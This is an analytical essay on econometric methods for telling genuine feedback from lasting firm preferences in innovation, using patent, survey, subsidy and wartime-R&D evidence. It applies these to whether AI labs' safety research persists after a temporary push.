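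These methods all assume the same r for every firm, which matters if past safety work makes a big difference at a small lab and none at a large one. Bonhomme describes a result by Gary Chamberlain for a simple case with two periods and a yes-or-no explanatory variable. Under sequential exogeneity, researchers can't determine the average effect from the data if it differs between firms, though they can sometimes put bounds on it. The number of possible instruments also grows quickly with the length of the panel, which makes the estimates unstable.

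### Counts of patents or papers

Counts of patents and papers are small whole numbers, and many are zero, so a straight-line equation fits them badly. The car study instead uses an exponential equation in which the firm's preference, h(i), multiplies the predicted number of patents. Aghion and colleagues estimated this equation in three ways.

Jerry Hausman, Bronwyn Hall and Zvi Griliches published the oldest of these methods in 1984. It takes a firm's total number of patents over the whole period as given and uses only how that total is spread over the years. Suppose the equation predicts that a firm files twice as many patents in 2003 as in 1993. A strong preference raises the number in both years by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and h(i) cancels out. The method drops firms with no patents of a given kind because they have no total to spread. This left 1,121 of the 3,412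 patent holders in the analysis of clean patents and 2,115 in the analysis of dirty ones.

The method is the count-data counterpart of fixed effects, and it also requires strict exogeneity. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that including past patents as an explanatory variable violates that condition. By analogy with Nickell's result, the method probably understates feedback.

In the 1990s, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen instead measured a firm's preference by its average output in the years before the sample starts. Luck during the sample can't affect that average, so sequential exogeneity is enough.

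But the method needs a long history. The car study's triadic patents begin in 1978, when the European Patent Office opened, and its regressions begin in 1986, so the average covers eight years at most. In the 1980s, firms also filed only about a tenth as many clean patents as dirty ones. Any part of the preference that this average misses raises both the firm's patent stock and its new patents, which makes the estimate of feedback too high.

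Aghion and colleagues designed their preferred method, which they call a control function, to avoid relying on early data. They estimate the main equation together with a second one, which infers each firm's preference from later years in the sample. They liken the method to a technique for linear equations that subtracts from each year the average of the years after it, whereas fixed effects subtract the average of all years. Subtracting only later years keeps this year's luck out of the adjusted figures for later years, so sequential exogeneity is enough.

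This approach suits an industry in which clean research took off late, because a firm's later years reveal more about its attitude to clean technology than the early 1980s do. It would give misleading results if the firm's preference changed, since its behaviour in 2004 might reveal little about what it wanted in 1990.

### How much the choice matters

The same equation, with the same control variables, gives these elasticities of new patents with respect to a firm's own stock of the same kind:

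| Method | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Control function | 0.293 | 0.539 |
| Hausman-Hall-Griliches | 0.426 | 0.649 |
| Pre-sample average | 0.883 | 1.067 |

A firm that doubles its clean stock files about 23 percent more clean patents a year according to the control function, and 84 percent more according to the pre-sample method. The standard errors are all about 0.05 or less, so chance can't explain the gap.

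Aghion and colleagues suspect that past patenting alone doesn't capture the whole fixed effect. If they are right, the pre-sample method should give the highest estimate. Some of their other results help test this explanation.

Firms with no patent history don't seem to be the main cause of the gap between the estimates, because a large gap remains without them. When Aghion and colleagues kept only the 1,270 firms with at least one car patent before 1986, the pre-sample estimate for clean patents fell only from 0.88 to 0.84, while the control function gave 0.32. So a short record seems to be a poor guide to a firm's later preferences even when it isn't empty. The late start of clean research can't fully explain the gap either, because the gap is as wide for dirty patents, and engine patents were common before 1986.

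The middle row is harder to interpret. If the Hausman-Hall-Griliches method understates feedback, the true value should be above 0.43 and the control-function estimate must be too low. But the same method implies that a 10 percent rise in fuel prices cuts dirty patents by about a quarter, which Aghion and colleagues call unreasonably large. They suspect this happens because strict exogeneity fails. When they dropped the first five years and started the sample in 1991, the method's estimate for clean patents fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Nickell's result would predict a smaller fall. The control-function estimate rose slightly, to 0.35.

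They prefer the control function partly because it fits best. They ran the same kind of simulation as for 2030 with each set of estimates, but from 1986 to 2005. The control function tracked the actual totals reasonably well, and the other two did much worse in the later years. This test is fairly demanding because an elasticity that is too high compounds over twenty years. But it only checks the industry's totals, and a model could get those right while attributing some of the effect of firms' preferences to their past patents.

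The two methods that handle fixed effects more fully give estimates between 0.27 and 0.43 for clean patents, depending on the sample. That range reflects the uncertainty in the car study better than 0.31 with a standard error of 0.026. Even this range assumes that preferences stay the same for twenty years.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many innovation surveys record only whether a firm innovated in a given year. An AI lab's record might likewise show only whether it published anything on a safety topic. The usual model for such yes-or-no data, the probit, turns a score into a probability of innovating. The firm's preference and its previous year's outcome both add to the score.

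The difficulty is how to treat the first year in the data. A firm that was innovating when the survey began may have been doing so for decades, partly because of a lasting preference for it. A researcher who treats that first outcome as random will attribute the whole difference between early innovators and others to past innovation.

Jeffrey Wooldridge suggested a simple solution in 2005. The researcher assumes that a firm's preference depends on its first recorded outcome, its observed characteristics and a normally distributed random term. Adding the first outcome to the equation then accounts for much of the preference, and standard software can estimate the model. Peters was one of the first to use the method to study persistence, with German survey data.

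Nobody knows whether preferences follow a bell curve. If a few firms care intensely about innovation and most hardly care, a bell curve describes them badly, and the differences in preference that the curve misses can be counted as feedback.

Giving each firm its own intercept would avoid the assumption, but the obvious way of doing so is biased in this type of model. *Topics in Panel Data Econometrics* works through an example with two periods and no feedback, in which the estimated effect of an ordinary explanatory variable converges to twice its true value as the number of firms grows.

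Newer methods keep the separate intercepts and deal with the bias. One approach uses only comparisons in which the preference cancels out. Suppose two firms are observed for four years, and one innovates in years three and four while the other innovates in years two and four. Both start and end the same way and innovate equally often. If each firm has a fixed preference and there is no feedback, the two records are equally likely. With feedback, the record with innovations in consecutive years is more likely, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of feedback. This approach uses only firms that switch between innovating and not innovating, and a large share of firms never do.

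*On the Estimation of True State Dependence in the Persistence of Innovation* (Arroyabe and Schumann, 2022) compares fixed-effect methods with the usual random-effects probit, which relies on an assumed pattern of preferences. Feedback accounted for an estimated 70 to 100 percent of firms' persistence in innovating with the probit, but about half with fixed effects. Arroyabe and Schumann conclude that programmes to get firms innovating for the first time are useful, but may not stimulate innovation in the long run.

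### Preferences that drift

Suppose the firm with the record no, no, yes, yes got a new research director at the start of the third year, who cared about innovation more than the old one, who didn't care about it at all. The first success didn't cause the second, but every method described so far would count this record as evidence of feedback, because these methods remove only the part of a preference that never changes.

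The problem is worse than it first appears. Imagine an industry with no feedback at all, where each firm's output is its usual level plus a temporary enthusiasm, v, and 70 percent of this year's enthusiasm carries over to the next:

y(i,t) = p(i) + v(i,t), with v(i,t) = 0.7 × v(i,t−1) + e(i,t)

Here e(i,t) is the new enthusiasm of that year. Since last year's enthusiasm is just last year's output minus the usual level, this can be rewritten as

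y(i,t) = 0.7 × y(i,t−1) + 0.3 × p(i) + e(i,t)

This is the equation for a firm with feedback of 0.7. The two industries would produce identical data, so no method that uses only the history of output can tell them apart, however many firms and years the data cover. A fixed-effects estimate from eight steps of data would be about 0.45 in both industries, which is too low if the true feedback is 0.7 and far too high if it is zero.

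Even the weaker condition, sequential exogeneity, rules out such drift. Bonhomme says that when a hidden factor lasts for several years and affects the explanatory variable, researchers need an instrument from outside the model. Older output can't serve as that instrument, because the same enthusiasm may have produced it.

The Arellano-Bond method includes a partial check, a test for luck that carries over between years. If luck does not carry over, the errors of two neighbouring changes in output should be related, because they share one year's luck, but the errors of changes two years apart should not be. The test would detect a three-year project that ends abruptly, but it would miss enthusiasm that fades smoothly by 30 percent a year, because that is indistinguishable from feedback.

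A researcher who knows roughly how long shocks last can instead use only instruments from before the shock began. For three-year projects, this means output from at least four years back. These older instruments are weaker, which makes the estimate less precise and can bring back the downward bias.

Some drift affects many firms at once, and extra terms in the equation can absorb it. Aghion and colleagues ran a version of their regression with the difference between a firm's clean and dirty patenting as the outcome, so that a general expansion of the firm's research largely cancels out. They then added a separate term for every combination of year and home country. The effect of the firm's own clean stock barely changed, from 0.048 to 0.049. (These figures are small because they are on a different scale from the elasticities above, so the two aren't comparable.) A national enthusiasm for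 clean cars, in Japan for example, therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though a change of mind at a single firm still could.

For a change at a single firm, such as a new chief executive, the researcher can give the firm separate fixed effects before and after the change. This splits the panel into shorter pieces, which makes Nickell's bias worse. In the earlier example, where the true value was 0.5, going from eight steps to four lowered the estimate from 0.295 to about 0.09. Separate fixed effects can also remove real feedback. If a lab promoted the head of its safety team because the team's past work was good, the new fixed effect would absorb some of what that work caused.

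The most informative check uses an outside influence on research, such as a subsidy. Suppose a one-year subsidy leads a firm to file 10 extra patents that year. If feedback is 0.7, the firm files 7 extra patents the next year and about 5 the year after. If the persistence comes from drifting enthusiasm, the firm files no extra patents once the subsidy ends. In a regression of this year's patents on last year's patents and both years' subsidies, the coefficient on last year's subsidy should be zero under feedback and −0.7 times the effect of this year's subsidy under drift.

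The subsidy must be unrelated to the firm's own enthusiasm, must not start projects that take several years to finish, and must come and go quickly. Aghion and colleagues tried to estimate when firms respond by including several past years of fuel prices in one equation, but prices changed too slowly from year to year for this to work, and the coefficients all tended toward zero.

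## How much of firms' persistence in innovation is feedback?

The car study covers one industry and measures feedback as an elasticity. A larger group of studies covers many kinds of firms and tests only whether innovating in one period makes a firm more likely to innovate in the next. Most of the data come from the Community Innovation Survey, a questionnaire that European countries have sent to firms since 1993.

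These studies usually report feedback as a share of persistence. Suppose 80 percent of this year's innovators innovate again next year, while 20 percent of other firms start innovating, a gap of 60 percentage points. If a statistical model implies a gap of only 30 points between firms with the same traits, feedback accounts for half of the persistence and differences between firms account for the rest.

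### Two estimates from one German survey

*Persistence in Innovation Activities?* (Peters 2005) followed 437 German manufacturers from 1994 to 2002 and 282 service firms from 1996 to 2002. It counted a firm as an innovator in any year in which the firm spent money on innovation, including research, new machinery, training and design. Firms also reported whether they had introduced anything new in the past three years, but those periods overlap from one survey to the next, so a single product launched in 2000 would make a firm an innovator in three consecutive surveys and exaggerate its persistence.

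About 89 percent of manufacturers that innovated in one year did so again in the next, compared with 15 percent of those that hadn't, a gap of 74 percentage points. In services the gap was 54 percentage points.

To separate feedback from lasting traits, Peters used the random-effects probit, which assumes that unmeasured differences between firms follow a bell curve. For a manufacturer with average unmeasured traits, having innovated last year raised the chance of innovating this year from 46 to 79 percent. This 33-point increase is 45 percent of the original gap.

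But few firms are average. Some are so committed to innovation that they would innovate whatever they did last year, and others would hardly ever innovate. Feedback can make a large difference only to firms between these extremes. When Peters averaged the effect over the whole spread of firms, it fell to 18.5 points, or 25 percent of the gap. In services, the effect was 20 percent of the gap for the average firm and 11.5 percent when averaged over all firms.

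Firms' lasting traits mattered a lot. About 55 percent of the manufacturers never switched between innovating and not innovating in nine years. In the model with the most control variables, manufacturers that had innovated in 1994 were 34 percentage points more likely to innovate in later years, about the same difference as for having innovated the year before. Innovating in 1994 probably had little direct effect on a firm's decisions in 2002, so the 1994 figure mostly reflects what kind of firm it was.

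Holl and colleagues used the same survey as Peters for 2002 to 2016, with the same definition of an innovator, a similar model and more than 15,000 firms. They attribute about two-thirds of the persistence in manufacturing to feedback. In services, the gap between last year's innovators and other firms is roughly 52 to 64 points, and 48 to 52 points of it remain in their model. That implies feedback explains at least three-quarters of the persistence in services, whereas Peters found 20 percent at most.

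The length of the firms' records seems to explain the difference between the two estimates better than changes in German service firms or different control variables. Peters kept only firms that had answered every year, while about half of the firms in the later study answered for fewer than three years in a row. If a firm has only two years of answers, its first recorded status and last year's status are the same, so its record can't distinguish a lasting trait from feedback, and the result depends on the model's assumptions. German service firms are unlikely to have changed that much in a decade. Different control variables probably don't explain the difference either, since Peters tried five sets and the estimate for services only moved between 10.5 and 13 points.

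### The Dutch result that changed

Research on Dutch manufacturers is often cited as evidence against feedback. *Persistence of Innovation in Dutch Manufacturing* (Raymond, Mohnen and colleagues, 2006) followed 861 firms through three survey waves covering 1994 to 2000. It counted firms as innovators if they had introduced a new or improved product or process. Of the firms that innovated between 1996 and 1998, 79 percent also innovated between 1998 and 2000, compared with 36 percent of the others.

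They estimated the effect of past innovation in three ways. When they ignored lasting differences between firms, the coefficient was 0.955, which would raise an otherwise even chance of innovating to 83 percent. When they allowed for those differences but treated each firm's first recorded innovation status as unrelated to them, the coefficient was 0.928. When they let the first status be related to those differences, it fell to 0.294, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Dynamics of the Innovation Process in Dutch Manufacturing*, a preliminary draft by Raymond, Mohnen and colleagues (2005), had also found that persistence in whether a firm innovates vanished after such controls.

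This is weak evidence that feedback is absent. The standard error is 0.187, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to one that raises a 50 percent chance of innovating to about 75 percent. With only three waves, a firm's innovation status in the first wave is also closely related to its status in the previous wave, and Raymond and colleagues acknowledge that the first may pick up the effect of the second. Short records can therefore bias an estimate of feedback down as well as up.

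The result also depended on the measure of innovation. When the measure was spending on research and development (R&D) instead of new products and processes, the effect of past activity remained significant. A firm can do R&D every year without introducing a new product or process every year.

The published version, *Persistence of Innovation in Dutch Manufacturing* (Raymond, Mohnen and colleagues, 2010), added a fourth wave running to 2002 and reached a different conclusion. It found feedback in high-technology industries but only spurious persistence in low-technology ones. AI labs more closely resemble the high-technology group. Peters likewise found that German firms were least likely to stop innovating in research-intensive industries such as chemicals and vehicles, although that comparison doesn't separate feedback from firms' lasting traits.

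Estimates of persistence also depend on how innovation is measured. Among the earlier studies that Raymond and colleagues summarise, most that counted patents found low persistence, while those that used R&D spending or innovation surveys found high persistence. A firm gets a patent only if it is first with an invention, and few firms are first every year. Persistence in AI labs' papers probably falls in between, because a lab can publish a useful safety paper on a problem that others have already studied.

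### Type of innovation and location

Karlsson and Tavassoli (2015), in *Persistence of various types of innovation analysed and explained*, estimated feedback separately for four types of innovation, which is closer to the question of research direction. They followed 574 Swedish firms through five survey waves from 2002 to 2012, though only the last three waves asked about marketing and organisational innovation. They used the same kind of model as Peters and calculated the effect for a firm with average traits.

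| Type of innovation | Gap between past innovators and others | Gap due to feedback | Feedback share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products | 55 points | 15 points | 28% |
| New production processes | 31 points | 12 points | 39% |
| New ways of organising the firm | 24 points | 12 points | 50% |
| New marketing methods | 22 points | 6 points | not established |

Of the first three types, products have the smallest feedback share but the largest feedback in percentage points. Firms differ a lot in how inclined they are to develop new products, which widens the original gap and makes feedback a smaller part of it. A funder should care more about the percentage points, since they indicate how much extra activity a push might cause. A large share may only mean that firms don't differ much.

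The estimates for process and organisational innovation are also less certain than those for product innovation. The organisational effect is only weakly significant and is estimated from fewer observations.

Karlsson and Tavassoli expected product innovation to be the most persistent because product development ties up money in specialised research units, whereas firms often get new processes by buying machinery from suppliers. By the same reasoning, a lab that builds its own safety team and tools would have more reason to continue safety research than one that pays an outside group to test its models.

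Feedback can also depend on a firm's surroundings. Holl and colleagues counted recent patents near each German firm, giving more weight to those relevant to its industry and leaving out its own. Where patenting within five kilometres was in the top quarter, 86 percent of innovators continued innovating the next year, compared with 75 percent where it was in the bottom quarter.

In the estimates, past innovation had a stronger effect on later innovation for firms with more patenting nearby. This difference shrank with distance and disappeared beyond about 30 kilometres for manufacturers and 10 for service firms. Nearby knowledge could affect persistence in two ways. Firms surrounded by expertise can hire help when they need it, so starting and stopping are cheaper, which should reduce persistence. But they can also learn more from their neighbours while they are active, and this effect seems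 to outweigh the first.

If AI labs behave similarly, a lab's safety research would be more likely to sustain itself near other groups doing related work. But distance may matter less for published papers than for informal advice and hiring. The study can't fully rule out that firms with a lasting commitment to innovation choose to locate near one another, although its model accounts for some of this.

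### What happens without the bell curve

All the estimates so far assume a particular pattern for firms' unmeasured traits. Peters wrote in 2005 that a fixed-effects model, which leaves that pattern open, would be preferable, but that the available method needed too much data. The Dutch researchers, with three waves of data, had the same problem. Later statistical methods made such estimates practical, and Arroyabe and Schumann used them to study the persistence of innovation.

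Their estimate is that feedback accounts for about half of persistence, compared with 70 to 100 percent under random effects, so the usual assumption makes feedback look 1.4 to 2 times as important. At the upper end, a policymaker relying on random effects would conclude that firms' lasting traits explain none of the persistence, when they explain about as much of it as feedback does.

Peters' German data suggest why. Most of the manufacturers innovated either every year or never, whereas a bell curve for firms' underlying tendency to innovate puts most of them near the middle. A model that places a constant innovator too close to the middle will attribute the firm's unbroken record to past innovation.

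The fixed-effects estimate may still be too high for the average firm, because it comes from firms that start and stop innovating, and these may respond more to their own past than firms that always or never innovate.

### How large is the share?

The estimates run from about 12 to 100 percent, which seems too wide to be useful. Nafizah and Roper (2025) note in their review, *Innovation Persistence*, that researchers define and measure persistence in various ways, and some of the spread comes from this. Peters' two figures for manufacturing, 25 and 45 percent, come from the same model and firms, and differ only in whether the effect is calculated for an average firm or averaged over all firms.

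The higher estimates are also the least reliable. Holl and colleagues' German estimate of two-thirds comes from a random-effects model with many short records. If the model overstated feedback by as much as Arroyabe and Schumann's comparison suggests, the true share would be between a third and a half. This adjustment is rough because the size of the error depends on the firms in the data, but it brings the estimate close to Peters' manufacturing range, the Swedish estimates of 28 to 50 percent and the fixed-effects estimate of about half.

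A quarter to a half therefore seems a reasonable estimate of feedback's share of persistence among manufacturers and other firms that do research regularly. The evidence for service firms is too inconsistent to support a range.

### Whether to innovate and what to research

These surveys mostly record whether a firm innovates at all. The largest AI labs do research every year, almost certainly including some safety research, so a yes-or-no record would show no changes to analyse.

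The reasons for feedback also differ. Much of the theory behind the surveys concerns the sunk cost of a research department, but an AI lab that gave up safety research would still have its department. Only investments specific to safety, such as specialised tools and experience, could keep it working on safety. This suggests that feedback is weaker for research direction than for the decision to innovate, though no survey study tests this.

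For labs that are already active, the amount of research is more informative. *Persistence of R&D intensities in the world's top investors in R&D* (Pigini and Sterlacchini, 2025) reports that companies in the same industry spend very different shares of their sales on R&D, and that those shares do not converge over time. The sample includes software companies, but the paper studies total R&D spending, not how each company divides it.

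A side result from the Dutch work is closer in form to the AI question. Raymond and colleagues also studied the share of a firm's sales that came from new or improved products, which measures its mix of products much as safety's share of papers measures a lab's mix of research. The 2005 draft found strong persistence in this share among firms that innovated in several periods. The 2006 paper estimated the share jointly with the decision to innovate and found a much smaller effect. Allowing for lasting differences between firms reduced the coefficient from 0.270 to 0.110, which was still significant.

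That means about a tenth of an unusual rise in the share (on the model's transformed scale) carried over to the next survey wave, two years later. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about a third would remain after one year. By 2010, with the extra wave, Raymond and colleagues found such an effect only in high-technology industries, and it was still small. A firm's sales can also stay tilted toward new products because customers keep buying them, and safety research has no counterpart to those repeat purchases.

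Karlsson and Tavassoli's Swedish study separates types of innovation but tests only whether each type leads to more of itself, not whether it leads to others. Of their innovators, 57 percent introduced more than one type at once. This gap is serious for AI labs. If a safety project led a lab to increase its safety and capability research equally, these methods would count the extra safety work as feedback, even though the lab's research direction had not changed.

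## Do temporary pushes change what firms research after the push ends?

The survey estimates of feedback rely on firms' own histories, so a drifting preference can always be mistaken for feedback. A temporary outside push, such as a short-lived subsidy, gives a more direct test.

Heckman cites two opposing views from the 1970s on whether a short-lived programme against unemployment has a lasting effect. Edmund Phelps argued that it lowers unemployment in the long run, because people who keep their jobs don't lose work experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed that some people are more prone to unemployment than others and that a spell without work doesn't change this, so in their model the programme has no long-run effect.

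### The lagged-shock test

In *Panel Data*, Gary Chamberlain calls the relationship between a push and a firm's output "static" if output depends only on the current push and the firm's lasting traits. In that case, last year's push doesn't help predict this year's output once a researcher accounts for this year's push and those traits. With feedback, last year's push still matters because the extra work it paid for left the firm with knowledge, tools or staff.

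In a hypothetical example, firms C and D each file 10 clean patents a year. A government pays C for 10 extra patents a year in years 1 and 2 only, and never pays D. The table shows C's patents under lasting preference alone, and under feedback in which half of any extra output carries over to the next year. D files 10 patents every year in both cases.

| Year | Extra patents the government pays C for | C's patents, lasting preference only | C's patents, feedback of 0.5 |
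|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 11.9 |

The test compares the firms in year 3, when both face the same conditions, so any gap that the funding opened between them must come from the past. C and D don't have to start out alike. If D usually filed 4 patents a year, researchers would compare how much each firm's output had changed since before the push.

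A related check adds last year's output to the regression. A particular negative coefficient on last year's subsidy would then be a sign of drifting enthusiasm. The economist Zvi Griliches derived that coefficient by assuming that enthusiasm fades at a steady rate. Chamberlain pointed out that the prediction holds however enthusiasm changes, as long as it is unrelated to the subsidy. This is very useful because nobody knows how quickly managers lose interest in a topic.

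Chamberlain also warns that the test can rule out feedback but can't confirm it, because past pushes may matter for another reason. Chamberlain's example is a farmer in a place where wet years tend to come in runs. If the farmer uses last year's rain to predict this year's and plants accordingly, the relationship between planting and harvests stops being static, even though last year's harvest doesn't affect this year's. Similarly, two years of subsidies might convince C's managers that the government will keep backing electric cars, and C would then keep filing clean patents in year 3 whatever it had learned in years 1 and 2.

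So the push must be unrelated to the firm's own plans, come to a clear end, and not change the firm's expectations or its chances of later funding. Governments seldom provide such a push because they like to fund firms that were about to expand anyway and tend to fund the same firms again. Velez notes in a thesis chapter on repeated subsidies that firms that have won support before are more likely to get it in later years. If C wins a smaller grant in year 3, its extra patents may look like feedback even though the government is still paying for them.

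Chamberlain showed that when push and output are both yes-or-no variables, one can always construct a hidden lasting trait that explains the pattern without any direct link between the two. Even with good data, researchers therefore have to assume something about the form of the equation. Assigning the push by lottery would avoid the problem, because winners can't differ systematically from losers. None of the studies below had a lottery, though an Italian subsidy programme came close.

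### Wartime research contracts

In June 1940 President Roosevelt authorised a committee to put civilian scientists to work on military problems, and in 1941 the government expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Bhaven Sampat, who studied its effects with Daniel Gross, calls it probably the biggest single shock to federal research funding in American history. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their work, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, the office signed over 2,200 contracts with companies and universities and spent roughly $7.4 billion in modern money. This more than doubled what the government had previously spent on scientific research.

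The push ended when the government dissolved the office, but Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that the office's work laid the foundation for postwar innovation policy.

Military needs decided the topics, so the push was largely unrelated to what the contractors would have studied otherwise. The choice of contractors was less random. In a 2024 American Economic Association interview, *The roots of US innovation clusters*, Gross says that places with more existing expertise were more innovative before the war, but their patenting wasn't growing faster than elsewhere. Gross and Sampat therefore compare changes in patenting, rather than levels, between counties and technologies that received a lot of OSRD money and those that received little. They also compare the United States with its allies.

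Gross's main example is Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed radar. Patenting there had been stable for about ten years before the war. It roughly doubled during the war, then fell back to its prewar level. After that it began to grow, while patenting in other Massachusetts counties mostly stayed flat. Patenting followed the same pattern across the heavily funded counties and technologies, with lasting growth after the initial surge and decline.

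The growth in patenting came in the fields that the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had funded, which is evidence of a lasting change in direction. By 1970, American patenting in those fields was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France. A doubling of a place's OSRD patents in the 1940s was also associated with 60 to 65 percent higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing there in the 1970s.

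But the timing doesn't look like feedback through a firm's own knowledge stock. If knowledge loses 20 percent of its value a year, about a third of the wartime stock is left after five years and about a tenth after ten, so the effect should have been largest right after the war and then faded, as in C's years 3 to 5. Instead, the effect was small or absent at first and grew later, so whatever caused the takeoff must also have grown.

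Local clustering fits better. NBER describes research communities of universities, federally funded research centres and private inventors forming around the wartime work. Each new arrival would make the place more attractive to the next. The war effort widened leads that already existed. Growth seems to have been concentrated in counties that already patented heavily in the same technologies before the war, and Gross and Sampat conclude that the war effort did not create these clusters by itself.

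Continued government funding is the obvious alternative explanation. The government still pays for federally funded research centres, and a county with a famous radar laboratory was a natural place to put one. The comparison with Britain and France has the same weakness, because the three countries also differed in what they could afford to spend on research after 1945. Besides funding research, the office chose problems, connected laboratories with the military and helped get results into production, and some of those working relationships may have outlasted it.

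The unit of study is a county or a technology. A county's patents can grow because new companies arrive that never had a wartime contract, so the study can't show whether a firm that got a contract in 1942 was doing different research in 1955 because of it.

### Paying firms to start research

Studies of subsidies follow individual firms. Arqué-Castells and Mohnen (2012), in *Sunk costs, extensive R&D subsidies and permanent inducement effects*, asked whether a single subsidy can lead a firm to do R&D permanently. Because much of the cost of starting is sunk, a firm may need a subsidy to start but not to continue. If a firm will start only when the government covers 30 percent of its research spending, but will continue without a subsidy, one year's payment is enough to make its R&D permanent.

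A yearly survey of 2,621 Spanish manufacturers from 1998 to 2009 is unusual because it also recorded which firms applied for subsidies and were turned down. Of the rejected applicants, 72 percent did research anyway, 24 percent stayed out of research, and 4 percent gave it up. Most applicants thus didn't need the money to do research, but some apparently did.

Arqué-Castells and Mohnen estimated that doing research in one year raised the chance of doing it the next by 37 percentage points. From this and the estimated effect of subsidies, they calculated how large a subsidy each firm needed to start and to continue. About 10 percent of Spanish manufacturers were not doing research and needed a subsidy only to start. Getting these roughly 3,000 firms to start would cost about €110 million once and lead to about €453 million of research a year. In a related paper on the same survey years, *Persistence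 in R&D Performance and its Implications for the Granting of Subsidies*, Arqué-Castells estimated that subsidies could permanently draw 9 percent of firms into research.

These results are simulated, not observed in 3,000 real firms that each received one subsidy. The 37-point figure comes from a random-effects model, a type that Arroyabe and Schumann found to exaggerate feedback. Evidence on the firms that matter is also limited, because only 6 percent of the subsidies in the sample, about 65, went to firms that hadn't done research the year before.

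The effect is no longer permanent in the version Arqué-Castells and Mohnen published in 2015, also called *Sunk Costs, Extensive R&D Subsidies and Permanent Inducement Effects*. In its new simulation, a one-time subsidy still raises both the number of firms doing research and their average spending, but the effect is completely gone after seven years. Firms have bad years at different times, and those that stop doing research have no subsidy to bring them back. The 2012 results were an early sign of this, since about 8 percent of the firms switched between needing a subsidy only to start and needing one all the time.

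A variant of Heckman's feedback urn describes this well. In it, the first black ball removes all the red balls added by the latest run of reds. Similarly, a firm that stops research has to pay the start-up cost again to resume, so its early subsidy stops helping the first time it quits. The extra €453 million a year would total about €1.8 billion if it shrank steadily to nothing over seven years, or €6.8 billion if it lasted for fifteen years, as the 2012 paper assumed. If the simulation is right, even the smaller figure is many times the cost of the subsidies.

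Sunk costs may not matter much in some settings. *Welfare Effects of R&D Support Policies* (Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen 2024), which uses data on Finnish research projects, found that how much firms spend on research matters, rather than whether they do any. The 2015 Spanish paper partly supports this. It estimates that the recurring costs of research are substantially higher than the one-time costs of starting, and that they keep many more firms out. A one-year subsidy does not lower those recurring costs after it ends. The large AI labs are closer to the Finnish case, since they started doing research long ago.

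*The Long-Run Effects of R&D Subsidies on High-Tech Start-Ups* (Koenig, Borgomeo and Miotto, 2024) has the best design in this group. It covers a 2009 Italian programme in which a scientific commission scored each project and firms above a cutoff got the money. Start-ups just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly identical, so comparing them is almost as good as awarding the money by lottery. Koenig and colleagues followed the firms for more than ten years and found a large rise in intangible assets, along with lasting benefits from the subsidy.

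That is probably the strongest evidence here that a one-time payment can have effects a decade later. It is unclear how far it applies to established companies, because a subsidy can decide whether a start-up survives and grows. Winning in 2009 may also have made it easier to win other funding later.

### The energy boom of the 1970s

The oil crises of the 1970s led to a push aimed at one field, energy research. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that American government spending on it rose from $1.72 billion in 1972, before the first oil shock, to nearly $11 billion in 1979, then fell and still hadn't returned to its peak in 2023. Margolis and Kammen (1999), in *Underinvestment*, included private spending and found that the total rose from $7.6 billion in 1976 to $11.9 billion in 1979, then declined through the 1980s. Energy's share of all American research spending fell from 10 percent to 2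 percent, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*.

Energy patents rose and fell with research funding. Margolis and Kammen found the two highly correlated between 1976 and 1996. Power Magazine describes a later study of more than 73,000 energy patents from over 100 countries. Its authors call the American slowdown in innovation "the direct result of disinvestment in research".

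The fall in patents after the money stopped fits a static relationship, with patents depending on the current budget, but it doesn't rule out feedback. C's patents fall from 25 to 17.5 in year 3 even though half of the extra output carries over. Detecting feedback would require an estimate of how many energy patents Americans would have filed in the 1980s without the boom, which we can't get from national totals for one country.

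Oil prices also fell, so companies lost their customers for new energy technology and their research funding at about the same time. A firm might have kept most of what it learned in 1978 and still had no reason to use it in 1986. Strong feedback seems unlikely because it would have kept patenting high for years after the budget cuts, but the fall in demand could easily have hidden weak feedback.

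Energy patenting eventually recovered, most of all in solar and wind power. Some of that recovery may have built on work from the 1970s, in which case the boom had a long-delayed effect, as the wartime contracts did. Or new markets may have caused it with little help from older knowledge. Grubb, Drummond and colleagues (2021), in *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems*, reviewed more than 200 papers and found that stronger demand, whether from energy prices, carbon prices or policies that build markets, raises patenting in all but a few cases. They also concluded that energy innovation reinforces its own direction. But they left out studies that looked only at publicly funded research, so their review doesn't settle whether a funding push has lasting effects.

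### Cheap gas and clean patents

The most dramatic recent change of direction went the other way. Between 2007 and 2018, new drilling methods raised American production of natural gas from shale more than twelvefold. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, show that green energy patenting collapsed at around the same time. American inventors filed 2,955 green patents at home in 2009 and 860 in 2016, a fall of about 70 percent. (Green here means renewables, nuclear energy and biofuels.)

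To see whether gas prices were responsible, Acemoglu and colleagues related patents in 32 countries from 1978 to 2016 to each country's gas price two years earlier. They controlled for permanent differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries at once. A 1 percent lower gas price was associated with about 0.25 percent fewer green patents relative to fossil-fuel patents.

The estimated effect of cheaper gas explains only part of the fall in the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents. If the price of gas halves, an elasticity of 0.25 implies that the ratio drops by about 16 percent. In the American data it fell by about 31 percent, from 1.47 in 2006–2010 to 1.02 in 2011–2015. The estimate leaves out the worldwide response to cheaper gas, so the true effect may be larger. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the results as correlations. They doubt that cheap Chinese solar panels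 were the main cause, because wind patents fell as well. Public research spending didn't show a similar reversal, but they can't rule out that inventors had used up the easy ideas.

Gas was still cheap when the period ended, so this case doesn't test what happens after a push ends. It does show that past work can do little to sustain a line of research. By 2009 green inventors had been building up knowledge for years, but their patenting still fell by more than two-thirds in seven years. This is consistent with the car study, where a firm's stock of knowledge had a moderate effect and fuel prices a large one, and it suggests that accumulated knowledge has a weak influence compared with a change in what is profitable.

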